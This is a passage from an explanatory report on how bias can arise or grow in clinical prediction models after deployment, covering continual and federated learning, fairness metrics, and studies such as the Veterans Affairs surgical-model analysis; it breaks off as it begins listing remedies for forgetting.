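# Bias that develops in clinical AI after deployment, and why federated systems may not detect it

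## Clinical models that keep learning, federated training, and how bias is measured

A clinical prediction model that several hospitals train together, and that keeps learning from new patients after doctors start using it, may become biased against some of those patients. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that such bias could seriously harm patients before anyone detects it, particularly because no one can inspect all the data used to train the model.

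Clinical prediction models take facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, and return a probability, for instance that the patient has a disease now or will develop one over the next ten years. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. A model is biased when it consistently disadvantages one group of patients, for instance by missing more of the sick people in that group. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) recall the best-known case, an American model that underestimated the future health needs of Black patients compared with those of White patients. This happened because its designers had used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and Black patients had poorer access to care. That bias came from a choice made during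 development, but Hatherley and colleagues are concerned with bias that appears later, in a model that may have been fair when it was deployed.

Their claim depends on two design features, continual learning and federated learning, and a model can have either without the other. Hospitals can train a model jointly and then freeze it, and a single hospital can keep retraining its own model.

### Locked models and models that learn in use

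A locked model keeps the parameters it had when it entered use. Parameters are the numbers, set by training, that a model uses to turn a patient's data into a prediction. Two patients with identical data therefore get the same prediction even if they arrive five years apart. Locking prevents bad updates, but it doesn't adapt the model to new scanners, a shifting mix of patients, or a move to a hospital unlike the one it came from. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic, which performed much worse in a new hospital than initial reports had suggested.

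Continual learning means updating a model with new data after deployment. Lee et al. (2026) distinguish systems that adjust their parameters in near real time from those that change periodically, either through retraining on a batch of recent cases or through recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed event rates. A batch update leaves time to compare the new version with the old one, but a model that changes after every case does not unless its designers build that time in.

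Developers could retrain the model from scratch each time on the old and new data together. Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual learning in medical image analysis* that this takes a great deal of computing and storage, and that privacy rules may have made the old data unavailable. Training the existing model further on only the new cases takes fewer resources. However, neural networks trained this way tend to lose much of their performance on the earlier data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

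Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such an update on a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They first trained it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.835 on new X-rays from the NIH but only 0.645 on X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. After further training on 5,000 X-rays from Boston, its AUC rose to 0.883 there but fell to 0.691 at the NIH.

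The simple average of the two hospitals' figures rose from 0.740 to 0.787. Anyone who looked only at that average would have approved the update, even though it made the model much worse for one hospital's patients. Of the six pairs of hospitals that Wu and colleagues tried, this one showed the largest gain. Across all six, the figure for the new hospital rose by an average of 0.075, while the figure for the original hospital fell by an average of 0.176.

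The experiment shows that an update can make a model better for some patients and worse for others. These losses may not occur in a carefully built system, because Wu and colleagues used standard further training, with no step to preserve what the model had learned before. Kumari and colleagues survey many methods designed to limit such forgetting. The groups that gained and lost in the experiment were hospitals, not groups defined by sex, age or race.

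A model can be updated after it reaches the market without continual learning. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but its developers trained the added component on the same group of patients as the first version, not on patients seen after the program reached the market. In 300 test patients, the new version flagged 44.6% of those with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the first version, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

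### One round of federated training

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together by sending model updates, not patient records, to a server. Hatherley and colleagues date the first paper on the method to 2016. The method is attractive in medicine because models usually improve with larger and more varied datasets, but privacy law and hospital policy make records hard to pool.

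Suppose three hospitals train a sepsis model together. A coordinating server chooses which hospitals will take part in each round and sends them the current model. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, behind its own firewall, adjusting the parameters to reduce errors on those patients. Because the patients differ, the hospitals produce three different versions. The server combines these into a single model and sends it out for the next round. Ordinary training stops after some number of rounds, but in a system that keeps learning, the rounds continue while doctors use the model, and each round adds data from patients who have arrived since the last one.

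The most common way to combine the versions in medicine is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging*, give the rule, which for *k* hospitals comes to

w′ = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (nₖ/n) · wₖ

where w₁ is the set of parameters that the first hospital returns, n₁ is the number of cases it trained on, n is the number of cases at all the hospitals together, and w′ is the new shared model. If the three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 cases, their weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Take a single parameter that ends local training at 0.40 in the first hospital, 0.10 in the second and −0.60 in the third. The average is 0.32 + 0.015 − 0.03, or 0.305. The smallest hospital's patients called for a parameter of the opposite sign, and the shared model hardly registers it.

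The formula includes the number of cases but no information about the patients. The server doesn't need data on how many of the 8,000 were women or over eighty, and no hospital can look at another's records. Hatherley and colleagues call this federation opacity.

Federated training has many variants. FedProx adds a penalty during local training that keeps each hospital's version of the model close to the shared one. In personalised federated learning, hospitals keep some or all of the parameters to themselves. Sun and colleagues describe one such method, FedBN, in which each hospital keeps its own normalisation layers (the parts of a network that rescale signals) and shares the rest. With personalised methods, each hospital runs a slightly different model, so test results from one hospital may not hold at another.

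Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish federations by who takes part. Cross-silo learning joins a small number of trusted institutions, each with a large, curated dataset. Cross-device learning joins many personal devices, such as smart watches, which each contribute a little data at irregular intervals and may drop out at any time. A hospital has enough patients to compare the model's errors in men and women, at least roughly, but a watch holds only its wearer's data, so any comparison between groups has to combine information from many devices. Bias is therefore easier to audit in a federation of hospitals, which is the kind that most of the medical argument is about.

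### Sensitivity, specificity, calibration and the fairness gap

Most clinical models return a probability, and the clinic chooses a threshold above which the model flags the patient for a test or a treatment. Two measures describe how accurate the flags are. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The counts below are invented and describe a model that a clinic applies to 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

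| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| of whom flagged | 186 | 31 |
| of whom missed | 14 | 19 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 950 |
| of whom flagged | 114 | 19 |
| of whom not flagged | 686 | 931 |
| Sensitivity | 186/200 = 93% | 31/50 = 62% |
| Specificity | 686/800 = 86% | 931/950 = 98% |

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a stated measure. The model's sensitivity is 31 percentage points lower for group B than for group A, and its specificity is 12 points higher. Across both groups, the model finds 217 of 250 cases, a sensitivity of 87%. This overall figure looks good despite the gap in sensitivity because four fifths of the cases are in group A.

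Calibration is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives many people a 10% risk, about a tenth of them should have the disease. Suppose the model in the table returns only two values, 62% for everyone it flags and 2% for everyone else. Among flagged patients, 186 of 300 in group A and 31 of 50 in group B have the disease, which is 62% in both groups. Among unflagged patients, 14 of 700 in group A and 19 of 950 in group B have it, which is 2% in both. The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but it misses 7% of the cases in group A and 38% in group B.

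This happens because the disease is four times as common in group A. Few people in group B look like high-risk patients, so a larger share of that group's cases are among the 950 people to whom the model correctly assigns a 2% risk.

Now suppose that the developers adjust the model until it has the same error rates in both groups, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In group A it flags 160 patients with the disease and 80 without it. In group B it flags 40 with the disease and 95 without. A flag then means a 67% chance of disease for a patient in group A and a 30% chance for a patient in group B. If the model still attaches one risk figure to every flag, that figure must be wrong for at least one group. The general relation is

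share of flagged patients who have the disease = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease. With sensitivity and specificity held equal across groups, a difference in prevalence produces a difference in what a flag means, unless the model raises no false alarms at all. The 2025 preprint of the review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, states the conflict in the field's own terms: when prevalence differs, a model cannot satisfy both equalised odds (equal sensitivity and equal specificity) and predictive parity (an equal share of true cases among the flagged).

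A model that returns many different risk values is less constrained than one that returns only two. It can be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates at one particular threshold, provided that the flagged patients in group A have higher predicted risks on average than those in group B. The error rates will usually become unequal if the clinic moves the threshold, and even when they are equal, a flag indicates a higher average risk in group A than in group B.

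So two auditors could disagree about the model in the table, one passing it on calibration and the other failing it on sensitivity, without either making a mistake. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing a measure as a policy decision, and that seems right. Where the main danger is a missed case, as with sepsis, the gap in sensitivity is the closest measure of the harm. Where a doctor and patient are weighing up a preventive drug against a predicted risk, calibration matters more because they need the risk to be accurate. A hospital has to choose the measure before it starts to monitor a model, since it could otherwise pick the one that makes the model look best.

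Matos and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 19 had been designed for health care, and just one dealt with clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. The reviewers are wary of most of the metrics. They advise against using equalised odds as a single score because a combined figure hides which kind of error is causing the problem. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* lists equalised odds as one of the two most common definitions in clinical prediction. Gaps in sensitivity are easy to interpret but depend on a threshold that may have no clinical rationale. For calibration, the reviewers want a plot for each group alongside any summary number.

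The reviewers also doubt that equality should always be the aim. An AUC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another may have very different clinical implications from 0.70 and 0.60, although the gap is the same, so they would rather ask whether the model is good enough for every group. Some gaps also have causes other than biased data. Fibresolve detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still largely normal, against 44.6% of cases overall. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues had expected this because early disease is hard to see on a scan. The program still serves those patients poorly, but the remedy would be a better test for early disease rather than a correction for bias in the data.

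Gaps between groups are hard to measure when a group has few cases. Group B in the table has 50 cases, and its sensitivity of 31 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 74%. Matos and colleagues note that published fairness metrics rarely include such intervals, although the intervals matter most for smaller groups.

Sensitivity, specificity and calibration all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can also miss bias that comes from the choice of outcome. The American model of health needs used cost as its outcome. A model that predicted cost perfectly would show no gap on any of these measures while still underestimating the needs of Black patients.

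Many developers do not measure fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness metric.

### How common such systems are

According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes over time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning by June 2026. *AEGIS* also reports that devices on the market are generally locked.

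Wu and colleagues grouped the FDA's approval documents up to July 2023 into 416 devices and read what the manufacturers reported about each new version. They found updates for 101 devices, most often a new prediction task. Manufacturers reported retraining six devices (1.4%) on new data, and they indicated how much for only three of the six. The true number may be higher, because manufacturers reported unspecified changes to the models in another 22 devices. Even if all 22 changes had involved retraining, the share would stay below 7%.

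*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a more recent count by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues, who identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make changes agreed in advance without a new application. This is not a count of models that learn in use, because a manufacturer with a plan may never act on it, and the Fibresolve update, made under such a plan, used no data from new patients. In the European Union, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* finds that the paperwork and cost of a fresh assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. These figures may not include models that hospitals build and update for their own use, and continued learning could be more common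 among those models.

The evidence for federated models is even more limited. Hatherley and colleagues list dozens of examples, including models for diagnosing COVID-19 and skin cancer and for predicting sepsis and kidney injury. They also describe large collaborations, including a tumour-mapping project with data from 71 participants on six continents. They do not say how many of these models doctors use in routine care, but one finding they cite suggests that the number is small. In most of the papers covered by a 2024 systematic review, local training needed graphics processors connected to the hospital's data, and most hospitals do not have these processors.

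Hatherley and colleagues do not name a federated system that keeps learning in routine care, and they present their claim as a warning about what such a system could do. For now, the claim has to be judged on evidence about its parts, which comes from models that hospitals have followed over years of use and from federated experiments on stored records.

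## Fairness drift: gaps between patient groups that open after deployment

Fairness drift is a change in a fairness gap after deployment. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, defined it as performance that drifts by different amounts in different groups of patients. The topic then consisted mostly of open questions: how to test whether a gap has changed, how to update a model whose gap has grown, and when a hospital should suspend such a model. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, later measured fairness drift over ten years of surgical records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals for veterans.

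### What does not count as fairness drift

A gap that exists when a model enters use is bias, not drift. The American model that used cost as a stand-in for health needs had such a gap from the start. A single evaluation can reveal a gap, but only a second, later evaluation can show whether it is growing. *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness*, for example, examined a tool that predicts flare-ups of lung disease. For flare-ups within three months, the tool's sensitivity was 59.6% for Black patients and 62.7% for White patients, and its specificity was also lower for Black patients.

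A model that gets worse for everyone at the same rate has not drifted in fairness. One of the VA models predicted which surgical patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Its accuracy, meaning the share of patients it classified correctly, fell over the years, but the gap between Black and White patients stayed stable. A model like this still needs repair to restore its overall quality.

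A change in the mix of patients can also change the overall figures. The invented model from the previous section finds 93% of cases in group A and 62% in group B, or 87% overall. If group B grows until it has as many cases as group A, overall sensitivity drops to 77.5%, although sensitivity within each group and the 31-point gap between them are unchanged.

Something similar happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In their 2022 paper, Davis and colleagues describe a model there that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. During its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the median rose to 136. For the kinds of patients the model had originally covered, the median was 22, so almost all of the increase came from the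 newly included patients, among whom true cases were much rarer.

It is harder to tell whether a gap has opened when a disease becomes more or less common within one group. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) analyze the case where only the proportions of patients with and without the disease change, while the symptoms and test results in each of these sets of patients stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity then stay fixed in every group, because sensitivity is measured only among patients with the disease and specificity only among those without it. But the share of patients flagged changes, as does the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

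In the previous section's example, the model had equal error rates in both groups, but a flagged patient had a 67% chance of disease in group A and a 30% chance in group B, where the disease was rarer. If both groups start with group A's prevalence and group B's later falls to its level in that example, the same 37-point gap opens without any change in the model's error rates. A hospital would detect this large drift if it monitored the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease, but not if it monitored only sensitivity. Retraining the model to better separate sick patients from healthy ones would be the wrong response, because its ability to do so hasn't declined.

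Some apparent cases of drift are doubtful. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time* (Handler, Lee and colleagues, 2023) checked a model that an Illinois health system built to prompt conversations about end-of-life care. It compared 47,750 admissions from 2018 with 29,062 from 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found no significant change overall. At the lower of two thresholds, 25% of all flagged patients in 2018 died within the predicted window, compared with 22% once non-Hispanic White patients were excluded. In 2021 the figures were 26% and 21%, and only the 2021 difference was statistically significant.

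Handler and colleagues compared each group with the whole population separately in each period. They did not test whether the difference had grown between periods, so their results do not establish that a gap opened during the pandemic. Deaths were less common in the smaller group in both years. Across all the groups they studied, the share of flagged patients who died closely followed the group's death rate (correlation 0.79). The existing difference in death rates explains most of the gap without any drift.

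Fairness drift should be measured from the performance gap between groups at launch, not from zero. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model with the best achievable performance for every group will usually perform better for some groups than for others, because the groups' data differ. Measuring drift therefore requires that the gap was measured at launch.

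### Why a change can reach one group first

Changes in who seeks care, and how, alter a model's inputs. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) followed a score that the VA calculates for more than five million veterans to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, 19 inputs, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays and laboratory tests, shifted markedly, mostly when the pandemic began. The share of high-scoring veterans who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while overall accuracy did not drift notably.

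Kolla and colleagues document drift but not fairness drift, because they give no results by patient group. Their study does suggest how a gap could open. A score that counts office visits as a sign of illness will be less accurate for patients who have switched to telephone calls. If one group switches earlier than another, the score will become less accurate for that group earlier too.

Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The researchers traced much of the problem to one input, the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals extracted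 differently from their records. After they corrected this, the shift in inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. The study compared two hospitals, but a single hospital could create the same mismatch in its own data over time by replacing its record system.

Some changes in the records affect only one group by design. Laboratories estimate kidney function from a blood test, and an older formula raised the estimate for Black patients. Removing this adjustment leaves White patients' estimates unchanged, but *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that it would lower the mean estimate among Black veterans from 82.9 to 71.6 and raise the share classified as having chronic kidney disease from 15.5% to 26.3%. According to *The Effects of Race on Acute Kidney Injury*, doctors routinely use these estimates to predict kidney injury after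 procedures that involve contrast dye. A model trained on the old estimates would start to rate many Black patients as higher-risk on the day the laboratory changed its formula, even though their kidneys had not changed.

This matters more for models that rely heavily on the estimate. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that a newer formula without race changed the estimates in a multiethnic European population but had minimal effect on patients' cardiovascular risk categories.

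New equipment can also introduce errors that fall mainly on one group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, summarise a 2020 study of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin. Dangerously low oxygen went undetected by the clips three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model that has always used these readings is biased from launch, but if a hospital switches from blood samples to oximeters while the model is in use, the bias begins after deployment.

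Changes in treatment work differently, because they may make an outcome less likely while the model's inputs stay the same. Suppose a new drug cuts the risk of readmission from 10% to 6%, and group A receives it a year before group B. A model that doesn't account for the drug still predicts 10% for everyone, which is now too high for group A. If group A makes up 80% of patients and the developers correct the model to fit the whole population, it will predict about 6.8% for everyone. The overall fit improves and the prediction is nearly right for group A, but the model now underestimates the risk in group B, which is still 10%.

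### Ten years of surgery in the Veterans Affairs system

The VA study tested whether corrections of this kind, aimed at the whole population, preserve fairness. Davis and colleagues collected 1,739,666 surgical cases from 2013 to 2023, involving just over a million patients. About 79% of the cases involved White patients and 91% involved men, although women's share rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period.

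The researchers used the 172,345 cases from 2013 to build three models, which predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Each was a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs followed those of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for more than a decade, and did not include race or ethnicity. The researchers set the threshold for classifying a patient as high-risk at 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia.

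They then ran two versions of each model on the cases from 2014 to 2023, one locked and one that could change whenever a drift detector found that calibration in the whole population had deteriorated. The detector also selected a window of recent cases, which a statistical test used to choose the smallest adequate correction. The options were to leave the model unchanged, shift all predicted risks up or down, stretch or compress their range as well, or bend the scale so that low and high risks moved by different amounts.

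None of these corrections changes the decision trees or considers which group a patient belongs to, so two patients with the same predicted risk receive the same corrected risk. If the model overestimates risk for men and underestimates it for women at the same predicted value, none of these corrections can fix both errors.

The detector led to two recalibrations of the mortality model (2014 and 2018), four of the pneumonia model (2014, 2016 and twice in 2020) and six of the readmission model (twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020). Every quarter, the researchers compared the performance of both versions of each model for Black and White patients and for women and men.

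The models performed differently across patient groups from the start. In the 2013 test cases, sensitivity was 13.8 percentage points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model. But accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women in all three models. Differences by race were small. Accuracy was 2 points higher for Black patients in the mortality model and 1.3 points higher in the pneumonia model.

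The gaps then changed as follows.

| Gap | Locked version | Recalibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Widened |
| Accuracy by race, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Accuracy by sex, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened, with no detectable difference |
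| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable |

The locked versions show that fairness drift can occur without continual learning. Even if a hospital freezes a model to keep it safe, the gaps between patient groups can change because the hospital's patients and care change.

In the pneumonia model, accuracy declined for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Black patients had started with slightly higher accuracy, so the gap probably closed at first and then reopened in favor of White patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap. Davis and colleagues report that calibration by race was generally stable, except that the gap widened in 2023 for the pneumonia and readmission models.

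The paper's discussion states that updating the pneumonia model reduced some of the growth in its accuracy gap between women and men. The statistical test in the results is a better guide, and it found no significant difference between the model with and without updating (*p* = 0.73 to 0.75).

Accuracy is also a poor guide to missed cases when an outcome is rare. It can be written as

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

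Only about 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia, so specificity accounts for nearly 98% of the weight in this sum. The gap by race therefore widened mostly because of false alarms, as the model labelled a growing share of Black patients without pneumonia as high-risk. We can infer very little from this gap about whether the model missed more pneumonia in one group than in the other. The same weighting explains how the model could be much more accurate for women than for men while missing a larger share of pneumonia cases among women.

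For the same reason, the best result in the table is less reassuring than it looks. Recalibrating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy and brought the gap between women and men back to near its starting size. But although the recalibrated model raised fewer false alarms, it missed more of the patients who were later readmitted. Its overall sensitivity fell below the initial level, while the locked version's had been improving.

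### How two measures moved in opposite directions

In the locked pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. Davis and colleagues measured calibration with an index of the typical distance between predicted risks and observed rates, where zero is ideal. Women started with slightly worse calibration, and the gap narrowed because the index stayed stable for women and got worse for men.

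A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one change can narrow one gap and widen the other. Suppose that at launch the model's predictions are off by an average of 0.7 percentage points for women and 0.3 points for men, while its specificity is 90% for women and 80% for men. Over the years, the model comes to overestimate men's risk, and their average error rises to 0.7 points, which closes the calibration gap. But the higher predictions also push more healthy men over the 3.7% threshold, so specificity for men falls to 72%. The specificity gap grows from 10 points to 18, and the accuracy gap grows with it. Because the model started with better calibration but lower specificity for men, a decline that affected only men narrowed the calibration gap and widened the specificity gap.

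Recalibration then reversed this narrowing. It improved calibration more for men than for women, probably because the data contained almost ten times as many cases involving men (1,580,989 compared with 158,677). In later years, the recalibrated model had a larger calibration gap between men and women than the locked model.

Davis and colleagues describe the original narrowing as an improvement in fairness, but it was one only in the sense that the scores became more equal. This happened because predictions got worse for men, which gave no woman a better prediction. The update that reopened the gap did not worsen calibration for either sex, so a hospital that judged it by the calibration gap alone would have rejected it for no good reason. This supports the view of Matos and colleagues that a model must perform well enough in each group. Checking this requires the figures for each group as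 well as the difference between them.

### How far the findings reach

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, but used a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05. They list starting gaps on nine measures for three models and two comparisons, 54 in all. Testing each gap for a trend in both versions of the model would take 108 tests, and about one would pass that threshold by chance even if nothing had changed. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three locked models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The widening by race appeared only in the pneumonia model and needs confirmation from another dataset.

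The researchers compared only Black and White patients because the other racial groups were too small to follow quarter by quarter. Native American and Alaskan Native patients averaged fewer than 300 operations per quarter, which means about three deaths at the overall death rate of 1%. Even among women, a typical quarter would probably include fewer than 90 pneumonia cases, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate change in sensitivity.

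The study's most important limit for a report on models that learn in use is that the researchers only recalibrated the models. The decision trees stayed as they were in 2013, while a model that relearns from new cases can change which patients it ranks as high-risk, for better or worse. The researchers also ran the models on stored records, so no prediction influenced anyone's care. The study is good evidence that gaps change over time and that correcting a model for the whole population doesn't reliably control them, but it can't show how large the gaps would become in a system that keeps relearning.

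Few later studies have followed fairness over time. Roy and colleagues note that little work has applied change-detection methods to the fairness of clinical models, and their own tests used only synthetic patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, found only one study that reported subgroup performance the way the review recommends, which includes separate figures for calibration.

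*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the VA study. The study used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. It divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared a model that was never updated with models retrained after each period. The effect of retraining depended partly on which data were used, but a model retrained on all past data had smaller average gaps in sensitivity than the model that was never updated. The gap between girls and boys was 16 percentage points instead of 21, and the gap by caregivers' education was 17 points instead of 25.

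These are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether the gaps were growing. Each dataset had fewer than 200 participants, and none of the models predicted well, with average AUCs between 0.59 and 0.65. The effect of retraining again depended on the measure. Retraining on all past data reduced the gap in sensitivity between caregiver-education groups but increased the gap in AUC from 0.07 to 0.10.

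Bilionis and colleagues also measured how often an update reversed a patient's prediction. By their definition, predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children versus 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of children from lower-income households versus 3.6% from higher-income ones. Such reversals can cancel out in a group's totals. If an update flags ten sick children whom the old model missed, but misses ten whom the old model flagged, sensitivity and the fairness gap don't change.

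## How the method of retraining creates bias

In the Veterans Affairs study, gaps between groups changed even in models that nobody updated, because patients and care changed. An update can also open a gap for a group whose patients and care have stayed the same. Developers may fit a correction to the majority, or new cases may overwrite what the model had learned about patients who are now rare in the new data. Retraining may also change individual predictions almost at random, more often in some groups than in others.

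### Corrections fitted to the majority

As in the earlier example of a new drug, a correction fitted to all patients can leave the predicted risk too low for one group. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of an event for every patient. The event occurs in 8% of the majority group, which makes up 90% of patients, and in 10% of the minority group, so the predictions are too high for the majority but accurate for the minority. Across all patients, 8.2% have the event, so the developers multiply every prediction by 0.82. This lowers the predicted risk to 8.2% for everyone, including the minority group, whose actual risk is still 10%.

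| | Majority (90% of patients) | Minority (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted before the update | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Observed | 8% | 10% | 8.2% |
| Predicted after the update | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Remaining error (percentage points) | +0.2 | −1.8 | 0 |

If the clinic offers a preventive drug to anyone with a predicted risk of 9% or more, all patients lose their eligibility after the update, including the minority patients whose real risk is still 10%.

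The remaining error in each group depends on its share of patients. If the observed rate is higher by *d* in the minority, and the minority makes up a share *m* of patients, the correction leaves predictions too high by *m* × *d* in the majority and too low by (1 − *m*) × *d* in the minority. The smaller the minority, the closer its error is to *d*.

A hospital could easily miss this shift in error from the majority to the minority. Before the update, the average error was 2 points for the majority and zero for the minority. Afterwards, it was 0.2 points for the majority and 1.8 for the minority. An auditor who compared only the sizes of the errors would find that the gap had narrowed from 2 points to 1.6, even though the minority now had the larger error.

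Correcting the model separately for each group would solve the problem if the developers knew who belonged to which group and had enough recent cases. Among 1,000 recent patients, 100 are in the minority, and about ten of those have the event. The 95% confidence interval for the minority's risk runs from about 5% to 17%, so the developers could not tell whether its true rate was 10% or the same as the majority's 8%.

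### Adding a test that only some patients have had

A more thorough update changes the weight the model gives each input and may add new inputs. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to patients who lack the new data. The study's model predicts, three hours after a patient arrives in the emergency department, whether the patient will be admitted to hospital. In 78,475 visits to one academic medical centre, 83% of patients had laboratory results by then.

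The researchers compared two updates trained on the same patients. One was an ordinary retraining on the old inputs, such as age and vital signs. The other also used the laboratory results and a marker of whether the patient had any. The laboratory results raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802. When each version flagged the 20% of visits it rated riskiest, the version with laboratory results caught 38.4% of all admitted patients, and ordinary retraining caught 35.9%.

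Among admitted patients without laboratory results, however, the new version flagged 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the old version. A typical test set contained 889 such patients, of whom the new version flagged about 38 and the old version 167. In 100,000 stays at a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Siddappa and colleagues had written down the loss they expected before running either test. Models built from decision trees also showed the loss.

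This update improved calibration for the patients who lost alerts, unlike the rescaling in the invented example. Of the visits without laboratory results, 22.7% ended in admission. The model with ordinary retraining predicted 33.9% on average, and the new version predicted 26.7%. Part of the loss of alerts was therefore a fair correction, because the old inputs had made untested patients as a group look riskier than they were. But the new version was no better at identifying the sick patients among them (AUC 0.729, compared with 0.733). Most of the loss arose because the model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk, which is true on average but misleading for those who needed admission.

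The rest seems to come from the changed weights. The weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41, probably because laboratory results carry some of the same information. An older patient without results therefore scores lower, because age adds less to the score and there are no laboratory results to make up the difference.

The loss affected every racial, age, sex and insurance group, but not equally. Among admitted Black patients without results at the second hospital, the share the model caught fell from 14.9% to 1.6%, the largest relative fall of any group. Black patients there were also the least likely to have results within three hours (62%, compared with 69% of White patients). An update of this kind can therefore make alerts unequal when groups are tested unequally.

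Changing the alert list worked better than changing the model. Siddappa and colleagues kept the new scores but used a separate threshold for untested patients, set so that this group received the same share of alerts as under ordinary retraining. At the first hospital, this brought the catch rate for admitted patients without results back to 18.7%, while the rate for all admitted patients fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. The catch rate for admitted Black patients without results was still lower than under ordinary retraining (11.7%, compared with 14.2%).

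Missing an admission three hours after arrival is not always dangerous, because staff may still order the tests. At the first hospital, the loss was smaller for the more serious outcome of intensive care or death. A list of the riskiest 5% of patients caught 22.7% of those who had this outcome instead of 30.7%, but each test set contained only about 24 such patients.

### Forgetting, and what each remedy preserves

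In the pneumothorax experiment, catastrophic forgetting made the model worse for the original hospital's patients. Within a single hospital, the same could happen to a group that has become rare in the latest data, for example because a clinic that served it has closed. Training lowers the average error over the current batch. If a group makes up 1% of that batch, training will usually make a change that helps the other 99%, even if it undoes what the model had learned about the group.

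Developers have several remedies, which preserve different things.

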